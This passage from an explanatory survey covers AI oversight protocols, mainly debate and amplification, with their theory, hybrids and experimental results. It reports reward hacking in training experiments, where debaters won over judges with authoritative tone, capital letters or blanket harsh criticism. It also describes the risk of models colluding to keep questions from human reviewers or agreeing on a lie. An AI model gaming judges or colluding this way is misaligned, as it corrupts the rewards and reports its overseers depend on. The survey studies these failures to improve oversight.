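The score in each round checks whether Bob's new estimates agree with his previous one. Let *p* be his previous probability. Let *v* be 1 if the draw makes the claim true and 0 if it doesn't. Let *s* be +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high", and 0 if she said "about right". With *k* rounds left, counting the current one, Alice receives

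(1/ρ)<sup>*k*</sup> × *s* × (*v* − *p*)

and Bob loses the same amount. In the final check, *v* comes from the human and the first factor is 1. At the start, Alice also receives (1/ρ)<sup>*d*+1</sup> if a random draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer.

The number ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in the subclaims. The stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round, so that if Bob is caught later, he loses more than he gained from earlier lies.

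#### A round with three subclaims

Suppose there is one round, and the top claim is true if at least two of three subclaims are true. All three are true, so to reverse the result, Bob has to treat at least two as false at once. If he gives each a probability ε of being false, the result can be wrong with probability at most 3ε/2, so ρ is 1.5. The opening reward is then 1/1.5<sup>2</sup>, or 0.444, the stake in the round is 0.667, and the stake in the human check is 1.

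The table gives Alice's average score. In the first three rows, she correctly answers yes. In the last row, she wrongly answers yes. Two of the subclaims in that row are false, and neither debater knows which subclaim is true.

| What Bob does | Opening reward | Consistency check | Human check | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 100% to the top claim and all subclaims | 0.444 | 0 | 0 | 0.444 |
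| Says 40% for the top claim, then 100% for each subclaim | 0.178 | 0.400 | 0 | 0.578 |
| Says 40%, then 60% for each subclaim | 0.178 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.578 |
| Says 0%, then 33% for each subclaim (Alice is wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, Bob understates the top claim but tells the truth about the subclaims. The draw always makes the top claim true, so Alice earns 0.667 × (1 − 0.4). In the third row, he keeps his story consistent by saying there is a 60% chance that two randomly chosen subclaims are false. This makes each subclaim 60% likely, and the human check exposes the error. Bob would have lost less by being honest.

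In the last row, Bob says that exactly one subclaim is true and that each has the same 33% chance of being true. If Alice picks a subclaim and says that 33% is too low, she gains 0.667 if it is true, which happens a third of the time, and loses 0.333 otherwise, so her average gain is zero.

If Alice knew which subclaim was true, she could pick it and beat Bob. But Bob may consult copies of Alice and do some extra computing, so if she can tell the true subclaim from the false ones, he can use her answers to improve his estimates.

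#### What the theorem proves

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves two results about Alice's average score.

If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable enough, an honest Alice earns at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>, whatever Bob does. In the example, this lower bound is the 0.444 in the first row. If the assumptions fail on a small share of questions, the result still holds for the rest.

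For any strategy of Alice's, honest or not, Bob also has a reply that limits her average score to

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> + η

where η is a small error that Bob can reduce by computing more. Lying on 10% of questions therefore costs Alice about 10% of what an honest prover would earn. Under suitable conditions, Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly at any equilibrium in which she commits to a strategy and Bob then replies almost as well as possible. Here, ε is a small error that the designer sets. The article recommends giving Bob several training updates for each one of Alice's, so that he keeps up with her.

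Bob's extra work can be large. The bound on it grows with 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, which is 512 for three subclaims but over a billion for ten, so each claim can have only a few subclaims. The bound also grows with 1/η<sup>2</sup>, and η has to be small compared with 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>. With ten rounds, this multiplies the bound by about 7,500 if ρ is 1.5 and about 18 trillion if ρ is 4.

### How much the stability assumption leaves out

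An argument is *ρ-stable* if small errors in the probabilities of its subclaims change the probability of its conclusion by at most ρ times as much. Suppose the example required all three subclaims to be true, with the stakes still set for ρ = 1.5. Bob could give the top claim a probability of 40% and say there is a 60% chance that one random subclaim is false. Each subclaim would then have a probability of 80%, so he would lose only 0.2 from the human check. Bob would gain by lying, and Alice would finish with 0.378 instead of 0.444 even though she was right about everything.

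Setting ρ to 3 would fix this, because ρ should equal *q* when all *q* subclaims must be true, and here there are three. But the training signal then becomes about as weak as if Bob picked branches at random from the whole tree.

The protocol still lets Bob beat a false argument when it is unstable, which is an important safety property, but it also rejects some true arguments. An honest Alice needs only one stable argument for her answer, but on some questions she may not have one, even when both debaters know the answer.

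*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* thanks Barnes for probing the stability requirement, and her experiments show why it matters. The honest physics arguments she and Christiano published were long, and a mistake at any of many points could ruin them. The paper expresses hope that important questions involve either mathematical claims, which debaters could write as proofs that a computer can check, or claims that rest on a lot of independent evidence, for which they could use the new protocol. The physics puzzles don't fit easily into either group, because they need a chain of exact steps but people argued about them in ordinary language.

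Two other problems remain open. People may make the same mistakes consistently, and debaters may choose subclaims in ways that hide information, as Jacob Pfau and Irving have warned. The theory is also so new that its details are uncertain. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem that came from defining stability through conditional probabilities instead of each subclaim's overall probability.

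### Choosing the branch by chance

Li and colleagues found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems in October 2026. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can win immediately by showing that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument, so he doesn't need to know which subclaim is false.

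Suppose Alice's claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and she says 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a 26% chance of finding an error. If she had said 50 papers support the claim, a single error could reverse the result, and his chance of finding it might be only 2%. The rules let him reject an argument that a single error could reverse.

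The general method gives each subclaim *i* a weight *t*<sub>*i*</sub> of at least zero. For every set *B* of subclaims whose reversal would change the conclusion, the weights must satisfy

∑<sub>*i* in *B*</sub> *t*<sub>*i*</sub> ≥ 1

Bob finds the weights with the smallest possible total. This total is the argument's *fractional block sensitivity*, the same ρ as in prover-estimator debate. He then picks each subclaim with probability *t*<sub>*i*</sub>/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, her errors form one of the sets *B*, so he picks an error with probability at least 1/ρ. With 66 of 99 papers, each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17, and ρ is about 3.9.

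Over *d* levels, Bob has at least a 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup> chance of reaching a false claim that the human can judge. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this minimum is 1 in 64, and about 190 debates are enough for a 95% chance of catching the lie. The full three-level tree, with 99 subclaims at each point, has 970,299 leaves. With ten levels, the minimum chance per debate falls to about one in a million.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a *black box*, using people's judgements without access to how they reach them. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and all the leaves are different questions, then any method that is right at least 95% of the time needs at least 0.9ρ<sup>*d*</sup> judgements. This count excludes Alice's predictions of what a person would say but includes Bob's, along with the judgements that the judge requests,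 so it sets no minimum for human time alone. Doubly-efficient debate could settle the same question with a single human judgement, but the computation would grow with the size of the whole tree.

These results make precise Barnes and Christiano's 2020 point about trusting an argument that is robust enough for random checks. They don't extend debate to fragile arguments. Li and colleagues suggest that a better protocol might exploit the limits of Alice's computing power, or use some knowledge of how human judgement works. They think it implausible that anyone could read human judgement like a program's code, as the strongest known methods would require.

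### Protocols without an opponent

If Bob only picks branches at random, he may not be needed. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, replace the two debaters with a single model that answers the checker's questions. They consider it risky to assume that two models are equally capable and that one of them is truthful.

Standard methods let a weak checker verify the work of one powerful, untrusted model, but they need an exact description of the computation, which nobody has for human judgement. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no single-model method works for every computation that relies on a black box. If the result depends on every answer from the black box, the checker has to verify them all.

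Chen and colleagues avoid this limit in two special cases. In the first, the final answer stays the same even if a small share ε of the human judgements changes. The most efficient version of their method then requires the checker to use roughly 1/ε judgements, so a computation that tolerates 1% errors would take some multiple of 100. They suggest making tasks more robust by rewording questions or taking the majority answer from several people. In the second, the black box follows a low-degree polynomial, a simple kind of algebraic formula. This could suit a database, but it is hard to see why human judgement would have that form.

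The first case is close to the condition in the newer debate protocols. Li and colleagues show that a step that tolerates a share ε of errors has a sensitivity of at most a constant times 1/ε. Their own condition is more flexible because Bob can check important subclaims more often. Their protocol also lets Alice build the tree during the debate, whereas the protocol of Chen and colleagues requires the full structure of the computation at the start.

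*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) proves that if the honest opponent in a debate can work efficiently, a protocol with a single model can give the same guarantees. The opponent may still reduce the human's checking work, as in doubly-efficient debate, where the human checks one well-chosen objection instead of searching the whole argument.

So far, little practical evidence supports single-model protocols. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) tests one that saves the model's state and returns to it before each question, much as cross-examination uses saved copies of a debater. On the largest problems, the model did about 60 times the work needed to compute the answer directly. The problems were also so simple that the checker could have estimated the answer from random samples without the model's help.

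All these protocols need someone to carry out the checks correctly. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) study a person who sometimes makes mistakes while reviewing a model's claim. Each extra check makes the reviewer more likely to catch a false claim, but also more likely to reject a true one. Suppose a conference schedule breaks one of its 20 requirements. An organiser who picks a requirement at random for each check needs 59 checks for a 95% chance of finding the problem. If she wrongly reports a problem in 2% of her checks, a schedule with no problems would pass all 59 only 30% of the time.

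## How to combine the two schemes

Debate and amplification differ in several features, and a designer can change these one at a time to create many intermediate schemes. Most proposals start with amplification and add an opponent, a reward for winning, or both.

### Training the Questioner as an adversary

In basic amplification, the Questioner copies the subquestions that people ask. Irving and colleagues suggest rewarding it for helping the Checker find inconsistencies in the Answerer's answers. In the hiring example, a round could go like this:

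1. The Answerer says that the applicant is unsuitable.
2. The Questioner asks whether the answer would be the same if she had a different name.
3. A separate copy of the Answerer replies.
4. The Checker accepts or rejects the original answer, and the Questioner earns a point for a rejection.

People no longer have to think of the question that exposes a flaw, so debate loses its main advantage in choosing subquestions. Two differences from debate remain: the copy that answers the subquestion has no stake in the top-level answer, and the Answerer and Checker still learn by imitation. Debate also gives the Questioner a bad incentive, because it earns a point for getting an answer rejected even when that answer was right.

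Hubinger's *A Concrete Proposal for Adversarial IDA* (IDA stands for iterated distillation and amplification) describes a milder adversary, which predicts how well X will answer subquestions instead of writing them. Whenever a person splits a question in two, the adversary scores both parts. The program sends the lower-scoring part back to a person, who may split it again, and uses X's answer for the other. This directs human effort to the questions X is expected to answer worst.

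In the count of primes below 1,024, a perfect adversary would follow X's mistake down ten levels to 1,001. Hubinger adds random noise to the scores so that the program sometimes explores the other branch. If the adversary scores the faulty half two points lower at every level, and the noise is of the type he uses at its standard size, the program picks that half 88% of the time. It then reaches 1,001 in 28% of its attempts, compared with one in 1,024 if it chose halves at random.

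This adversary learns to predict accurately, so it gains nothing by making a good answer look bad. But it can choose only among subquestions that somebody has asked, so it would never bring up the applicant's name. It also learns what counts as a mistake from people's answers, so it misses mistakes that people share.

Shah suggested letting the program send neither, one or both subquestions to a person, depending on the scores. Hubinger agreed that this was probably an improvement, but said the designer would need to adjust the threshold over time because the adversary's early predictions are very poor.

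Hubinger also lists three risks:

- X or the adversary may become much stronger than the other. Letting each consult the other might help.
- If both have goals of their own, they could cooperate to keep a particular question from ever reaching a person.
- Neither may know where an error is, as with the factors of RSA-2048.

### Adding human demonstrations to debate

Irving and colleagues also suggest moving debate toward amplification by training debaters on statements people have written. A person could read a debate up to some point and write the next statement. The debater would learn to produce that statement with higher probability, while still learning from the judge's verdicts.

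This gives debate some of amplification's feedback on single steps. It should help most early on, when an untrained debater rarely says anything relevant and can learn little from winning or losing. The structure of the game stays the same, since debaters still defend their own subanswers and the opponent still chooses the path.

The designer has to decide how long the demonstrations should count in training. If they keep a large weight, debaters stay close to human skill. If their weight falls to zero, they give the model a head start, but only the verdicts shape its final form. Today's language models already have much of this head start, because they learn to predict human writing, including arguments, before anyone trains them to debate.

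### Amplification with reinforcement learning

In the 2018 discussion with Irving, Christiano described a version of amplification in which X learns from a person's choices. Suppose the question is what a transit design will cost:

1. X gives two answers, 380 million and 420 million dollars.
2. H asks X subquestions, such as how much the tunnels will cost.
3. H picks the better answer, and X becomes more likely to give answers like it.
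4. When the program draws the tunnel question for training, X gives two answers to that as well, and H chooses between them in the same way.

X therefore still gains nothing by slanting the tunnel estimate toward either total. Christiano considered this the most important remaining difference from debate.

The change removes the difference between imitation and reinforcement learning. X can give a better answer than any person would have written, and H chooses between two candidates much as a judge chooses between debaters. But neither candidate has an advocate looking for flaws in the other, and nothing directs training toward an error deep in the tree.

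Reinforcement learning also teaches X to exploit H's consistent mistakes, as it does in debate. Christiano expected to combine reinforcement learning with imitation in the long run. Hubinger's *Synthesizing amplification and debate* (2020) quotes a comment in which Christiano imagined training an agent and a question-answerer jointly, so that each update improves both. If the question-answerer were trained after the agent, it would know less than the agent and couldn't provide a good reward.

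### Hubinger's debate between amplified models

Hubinger was sceptical of adding reinforcement learning to amplification, and he proposed debate as a way to address some of his concerns. His debaters are two copies of Amplify(X), each a person working with X. Training goes as follows:

1. The program draws a question.
2. One debater gives an argument, which includes the answer it favours.
3. The program saves the argument along with a record of how the debater produced it, so that others can inspect the process.
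4. Amplify(X) decides whether the argument is a sufficient answer. If not, the other debater takes a turn.
5. When the debate ends, Amplify(X) decides which side's arguments were more helpful.
6. X trains on the result.

X receives a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. It also has an imitation loss, which measures how far its own answers are from those of Amplify(X), and a penalty for anything that Amplify(X) judges potentially catastrophic. Leaving out the penalty, the simplest way to combine the signals is a weighted sum:

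loss = *w* × (imitation loss) − (1 − *w*) × (debate reward)

Suppose X can make an unusual argument that wins but has an imitation loss of 0.5, or a familiar one that loses but has an imitation loss of 0.1. With *w* = 0.9, the unusual argument has a total loss of 0.35 and the familiar one 0.19, so training favours the familiar one. With *w* = 0.5, the totals are −0.25 and 0.55, so training favours the unusual one, as it does for any *w* below 5/6.

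Hubinger gives two alternatives to a weighted sum. The designer can maximise the debate reward while keeping the imitation loss below a limit, or count imitation as part of the reward.

#### The weight and the stopping rule

The weight *w* is one of two controls that move the procedure between the original schemes. At *w* = 1, X only imitates Amplify(X), which is pure amplification. At *w* = 0, X learns only from winning and losing debates. A designer could start with *w* between 0 and 1 and gradually raise it to 1, so that the debate reward helps X learn but the final stage trains it only to imitate.

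The other control is when the debate stops. If it always stops after the first argument, there is no opponent and the procedure reduces to amplification. The longer it continues, the closer it comes to pure debate. Hubinger likes that this control can adjust itself, since the debate stops early when amplification is giving good answers and continues when it isn't.

The automatic adjustment has a weakness, because Amplify(X) determines whether its own side's answer is good enough. If it is wrongly confident that there are 173 primes below 1,024, the debate ends before an opponent can point out that 1,001 is not prime. A commenter raised the opposite problem, that a weak model might never rate its answer as good enough, so the debate might never stop. Either way, the designer would need an independent rule, such as a minimum and maximum number of turns.

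Even at the debate end, the procedure differs from the game Irving and colleagues describe, because the judge has X's help and a person helps produce the arguments. Hubinger hopes to gain debate's incentive to find arguments people would have missed, and to have debaters inspect each other for deception. He calls it "quite questionable" whether the trained model would pursue the intended goal, and says this probably depends on the inspection tools.

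#### A person between the model and the game

Shah objected that self-play may no longer lead to the equilibrium that makes debate attractive. The person who turns X's suggestion into an argument isn't trying to win a zero-sum game.

He illustrated this with someone who advises a rock-paper-scissors player. The player always follows advice to play rock or scissors. When the advice is paper, he plays paper two times in three and rock the other time. If the adviser recommends rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*, he plays:

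- rock with probability *r* + *p*/3
- paper with probability 2*p*/3
- scissors with probability *s*

At equilibrium, he should play each move a third of the time, which requires *p* = 1/2, *s* = 1/3 and *r* = 1/6. If the adviser instead recommended each move equally often, he would play rock 4/9 of the time, paper 2/9 and scissors 3/9. An opponent who always played paper would then win 4/9 of the games and lose 3/9.

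The best argument for X to suggest is therefore different from the best argument to make. In a debate, if people tone down every claim X suggests, X may learn to exaggerate so that the final argument has the right strength. This becomes a problem after training, when X answers directly and nobody tones down its claims.

The imitation loss has the opposite effect, as Shah also noted. When X recommends paper half the time, the player chooses it a third of the time, so imitation trains X to recommend it a third of the time. The player then chooses paper two-ninths of the time, and imitation lowers X's rate again. The rate stops falling only when X never recommends paper.

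Shah suggested that the distortion might not be a problem, because anyone reliable enough to use in amplification may make X more capable. He also suggested that it might be enough for the person and X together to produce true and useful arguments, even if they don't play the game perfectly. Hubinger replied that this was basically his view. He mostly wanted the procedure to end in amplification, so he wasn't very worried about the debate equilibrium changing. He also expected X and Amplify(X) to become nearly identical in most cases, which would restore the usual equilibrium for a designer who wanted to end in debate.

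His first point is convincing, because a shifted equilibrium matters little if imitation ultimately determines the outcome. The second depends on why X and Amplify(X) differ. More training can close a gap caused by X's lack of skill. In Shah's example, the gap comes from the player's habit, and X and Amplify(X) agree only when X never plays paper, which makes the player easy to beat.

### Hybrids since 2025

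Newer debate protocols build amplification's tree into the rules. In the protocol by Li and colleagues, everyone agrees in advance on a simple way to combine subanswers, such as a majority vote, and this replaces the Checker. But Alice still answers her own subclaims, so the protocol lacks amplification's independent copies.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) also follows a single path, through criticisms of criticisms, but drops the zero-sum game. The judge can reject both sides or accept a point on which they agree, and so doesn't have to choose between two bad arguments. But the two sides are no longer rewarded for exposing each other's mistakes.

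*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* uses a form of debate training that resembles amplification with an adversarial Questioner, although every signal comes from reinforcement learning. Alice proposes a solution, Bob only criticises it, and a language model decides whether Alice was right. Bob learned to write in capitals and call flaws catastrophic. Accuracy collapsed in early trials that didn't limit the length of his visible criticism, so the researchers had to add a limit. A Questioner that earns points for rejections could develop the same habits.

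Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, mixed the two kinds of training in a version of prover-estimator debate. They used reinforcement learning to train the prover, which splits claims about a long passage into subclaims. They trained the estimator by supervised learning on subclaims labeled true or false, so it got feedback on individual steps, as in amplification.

The experiments used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, with stronger language models standing in for the human judge. The training failed. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover hardly changed from its starting point. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims above them, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability close to 50%.

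Guan and Hou conclude that ordinary training may not reach the theoretical equilibrium, and they call the problem structural. Their evidence doesn't establish that it is structural, because the small models, shallow trees and noisy labels they report could also explain the result. A prover that can't write relevant subclaims isn't yet playing the game, so its failure is weak evidence about the game's incentives. They recommend first checking that the labels are reliable, then training the estimator alone, and only then training both models together.

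### Two shortcuts through one computation

The 2025 discussion of prover-estimator debate treats both schemes as ways to speed up one large computation, which follows every branch of the question tree. Amplification trains a model to predict the result of this computation, while debate uses an opponent to find the branch that matters. Irving writes the full computation as *M*(*H*), where *M* is the procedure and *H* is the human who answers its questions, usually at the leaves.

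The safety of either scheme then depends on two questions:

- Is the full computation safe, even with small changes to it?
- Does training arrive at the full computation or one of these slightly changed versions?

The small changes matter because no trained model will reproduce the computation exactly.

Mixing rewards or choosing branches more cleverly can improve only the result of training. Neither can correct a mistake that people make consistently, such as taking 1,001 for a prime, because that mistake is already part of the full computation. A Questioner that writes new subquestions can do more, because its questions, such as one about the applicant's name, become part of the tree and so change the computation.

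*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, makes a similar division. Besides debate and a solution to obfuscated arguments, its safety case requires good human input, which affects whether the full computation is safe. It also requires exploration guarantees, or assurance that training tries enough of the possible behaviours, which affect where training ends up.

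Irving suggests a way to make the computation itself tolerate human errors. Before the debate, the program saves a copy of Bob that can mark up to a fixed share ε of all questions as ones people may get wrong. Bob can then replace the human's answer to any marked question. If both sides play perfectly, Alice wins only when she has an argument that holds even if that share of the answers is wrong.

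The strictness of this rule depends on which questions count toward the share. With ε at 1%, Bob could replace 10 of the 1,024 answers in the prime count. If the share were taken from a million questions of the kind people normally receive, he could replace 10,000 and so overturn every answer in the debate. Counting only questions that debates reach avoids this, but Irving warns that trained debaters may concentrate on strange questions that people get wrong unusually often. One replaced answer could defeat a correct count of 172, so the rule can protect only conclusions that don't depend on every answer being right.

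## What tests with people and language models have found

Most experiments on debate measure how often a weaker judge picks the right answer. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) describes them as comparing debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer the experimenters assign at random. The consultant faces no opponent, so the difference in the judge's accuracy between the two shows the effect of having an opponent.

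Amplification has far less evidence behind it than debate. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) lists it among the methods that researchers have proposed but not yet evaluated on realistic tasks. No published experiment seems to have run debate and amplification on the same questions, so we can't tell from the evidence which works better. Experiments have tested some of the differences between them, such as adding an opponent, training players to win and splitting up questions.

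### An opponent compared with a single adviser

The first experiments with text used multiple-choice questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset, which only the debaters could read in full. Debates of one or two turns between people did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues then found that judges did better with two human debaters than with one human consultant. Zhang and colleagues note that many errors under consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

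*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result with language models. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges reach correct answers, and helped more when the experimenters optimised the debaters for persuasiveness.

When the judge can't see the passage, the honest debater's job is fairly easy, because one good quotation can settle the question. But a person overseeing a more capable AI system may have all the material and still be unable to evaluate the answer. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested this harder case in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), covering mathematics, coding and logic as well as reading. Debate still beat consultancy, but when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not significantly outperform asking the judge for an answer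 without a debate.

How well debate compares also depends on the baseline. In ordinary consultancy, half the consultants have to defend a wrong answer, so a judge who always believed them would be right half the time. In *open consultancy*, the consultant argues for the answer it prefers, so if it chose correctly 70% of the time, the same judge would be right 70% of the time. Ordinary consultancy is therefore an easier baseline for debate to beat.

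#### Debate as a source of rewards

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, compares debate with the harder baseline, open consultancy. In both, Alice writes a solution to a problem and argues for it, and a judge who sees the whole problem labels the solution correct or incorrect. During training, that label would be Alice's reward. Debate adds Bob, who reads the solution and decides whether to agree with it.

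The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver has to work out an abstract rule and apply it to a grid. The study measured the judge's performance by *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for the labels "correct" and "incorrect". Each F1 score combines how often the judge was right when using the label with what share of the solutions that deserved the label received it. Macro-F1 penalises a judge who accepts everything. If Alice is right on 70 of 100 problems and the judge accepts all 100 solutions, the judge is 70% accurate, but the F1 score is 82% for "correct" and zero for "incorrect", so macro-F1 is 41%.

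The table shows each pair of models, how often each model could solve the problems alone, and how many points debate added to macro-F1. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts for which the judge had itself worked through the problem.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Debater alone | Judge alone | Gain from debate | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
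| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped the first three pairs and made no significant difference to the other two. Their judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions in the first three pairs. Accepting a wrong solution is the error that matters most in training, because it rewards a model for being wrong. The size of the gain is less certain, since the first pair's gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler instruction.

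In the three successful pairs, Bob was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked his claims. In the other two, Bob was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised them. Bob was better at checking solutions than at writing them in all five pairs, so that advantage alone wasn't enough. The result fits Barnes's point that debate can't bring out knowledge the debaters lack. However, as the study acknowledges, five pairs are too few to separate the effect of these two conditions from that of the models' general ability.

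A developer could test for both conditions before training, using problems with known answers. The test would be less informative about questions nobody can answer, where a critic's advantage is hard to measure.

#### People and weaker models as judges

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge factual claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose by 6.9% with debate and fell by 1.3% with consultancy. Debate's advantage was 15.2% for people who started with mainstream beliefs but only 4.7% for sceptics. Language models given a demographic profile and prior beliefs to adopt reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for people.

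A larger study from October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, reached a less favourable conclusion about models. It used 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten subjects in science and technology that few people know well, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, for three turns of up to 100 words. The judge picked a statement before the debate and again after it. The study recruited 507 people across its experiments, and each person saw only one exchange.

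The table gives the percentage of correct choices before and after the exchange. The *p*-value is the chance of a change at least this large if the exchange had no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its *p*-value is below .05.

| Judge | Method | Before | After | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
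| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.85% | 90.40% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 92.93% | 95.96% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Debate | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | Debate | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.26% | 78.95% | .068 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.38% | 76.56% | .041 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

People's accuracy improved by 16 percentage points with debate, but this probably overstates the benefit. The debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, while the consultancy group started slightly above it. After the exchanges, the two groups were only 9 points apart.

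The comparison between people and models has a similar problem. The models had probably seen most of the facts in training, so a debate could lower their accuracy more than raise it. The researchers also tried instructing models to hold false beliefs, but a model that stays wrong may just be following those instructions. The results are a good reason not to assume that a model can replace a human judge, but they don't show that people judge debates better in general.

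The study also tested ways to get better verdicts from people. People who had read a debate judged correctly 61.3% of the time. Judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were correct 75.0% of the time, but they made up only 27.6% of all judgments. A designer could train on these confident judgments alone, but would have to discard most of the human work. When people voted and their votes were weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards.

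When language models acted as judges, going from three judges to seven brought no significant gain. Judges that were copies of one model tended to follow the majority when they discussed their verdicts. In panels of three, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. Panels of different models showed the reverse pattern. This somewhat supports the idea that diverse judges protect against shared errors, but the mixed panels also used different personas, so the benefit may not come from using different models.

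#### Letting the two sides agree

An opponent might help by raising good objections even if neither side is trying to win. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested a cooperative alternative on expert-level questions. They selected questions on which two models gave different answers and at least one was right. In debate, each model had to keep defending its answer. In the cooperative version, the models took these steps:

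1. Each reads the other's argument and identifies the *crux*, the premise or step that causes the disagreement.
2. Each reconsiders its answer in light of the crux, and either keeps it or adopts the other's.
3. They repeat this until they agree or run out of turns.
4. The judge reads the exchange and gives a final answer.

Judges averaged 62.1% accuracy with the cooperative version and 49.2% with debate. Picking one of the two answers at random would be right about half the time, so debate seems to have given these judges almost no usable information.

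The result seriously challenges debate as a way to get answers from honest models that sometimes make mistakes. It is weaker evidence about safety, because Jiang and colleagues assume that both models follow instructions and reason reliably. They acknowledge that their method is vulnerable if a model is dishonest, and say the same of debate. Irving and colleagues chose a zero-sum game partly because models that share a reward could agree on a lie. The experiment also forced one debater to defend a wrong answer, which Irving and colleagues' rules never require.

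### Training debaters by self-play

An opponent who helps a judge today may learn to mislead the judge over thousands of training updates. Early attempts to train debaters did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first success, on QuALITY passages that the judge couldn't see. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* puts the gain in accuracy at about 4%. But the experimenters assigned each debater an answer, so the study couldn't show whether training leads models to choose better answers. Developers care most about that choice because they would use only the model's opening answer after training.

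#### When the judge gets worse

*Research update: RL on Debate Games*, a forum report from July 2026, lets Alice choose her answer. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. They debated competition mathematics problems, so the researchers could check Alice's answers without using them in training. The study compared four kinds of training:

- Alice alone, rewarded when her answer was correct, as an upper limit
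- Alice alone, rewarded when the judge accepted her solution
- Alice's solution followed by Bob's criticism
- the same, followed by Alice's reply and a final statement from Bob

With the weak judge, Alice's accuracy rose in all four versions, and her final accuracy in both debate versions was between that of the two versions without Bob. But the judge got worse. In the longer debates, its share of right verdicts fell sharply after the first 50 updates, mostly because it began to reject correct solutions. Bob had learned to criticise every solution harshly, even correct ones.

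Alice could still improve because her training depended on how differently the judge treated right and wrong solutions. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones, then becomes harsher and accepts only 30% and 5%. If Alice is right 80% of the time, the judge's accuracy drops from 88% to 43%. But a right solution is six times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one, so Alice still has a reason to get the answer right. The signal is weaker, though, and it would disappear if the judge rejected everything.

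The report contains good reasons for caution about its positive result. It shows one training run of each kind, and the researchers had put more effort into improving the instructions for debate than for the version with only Alice and the judge. When the judge was as strong as the debaters, the four kinds of training gave similar results.

#### When the judge holds up

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind in August 2026, used stronger models and harder mathematics. *Reward hacking* means earning a higher reward without doing the task better. *RLAIF*, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses a language model as the judge. The debaters were versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each solution. If six favoured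 Alice, it received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25.

When Alice trained alone, her accuracy peaked and then fell as she learned tricks that had nothing to do with mathematics, such as writing in an authoritative tone or declaring a problem flawed. One trick appeared in about 90% of her solutions within the first third of training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

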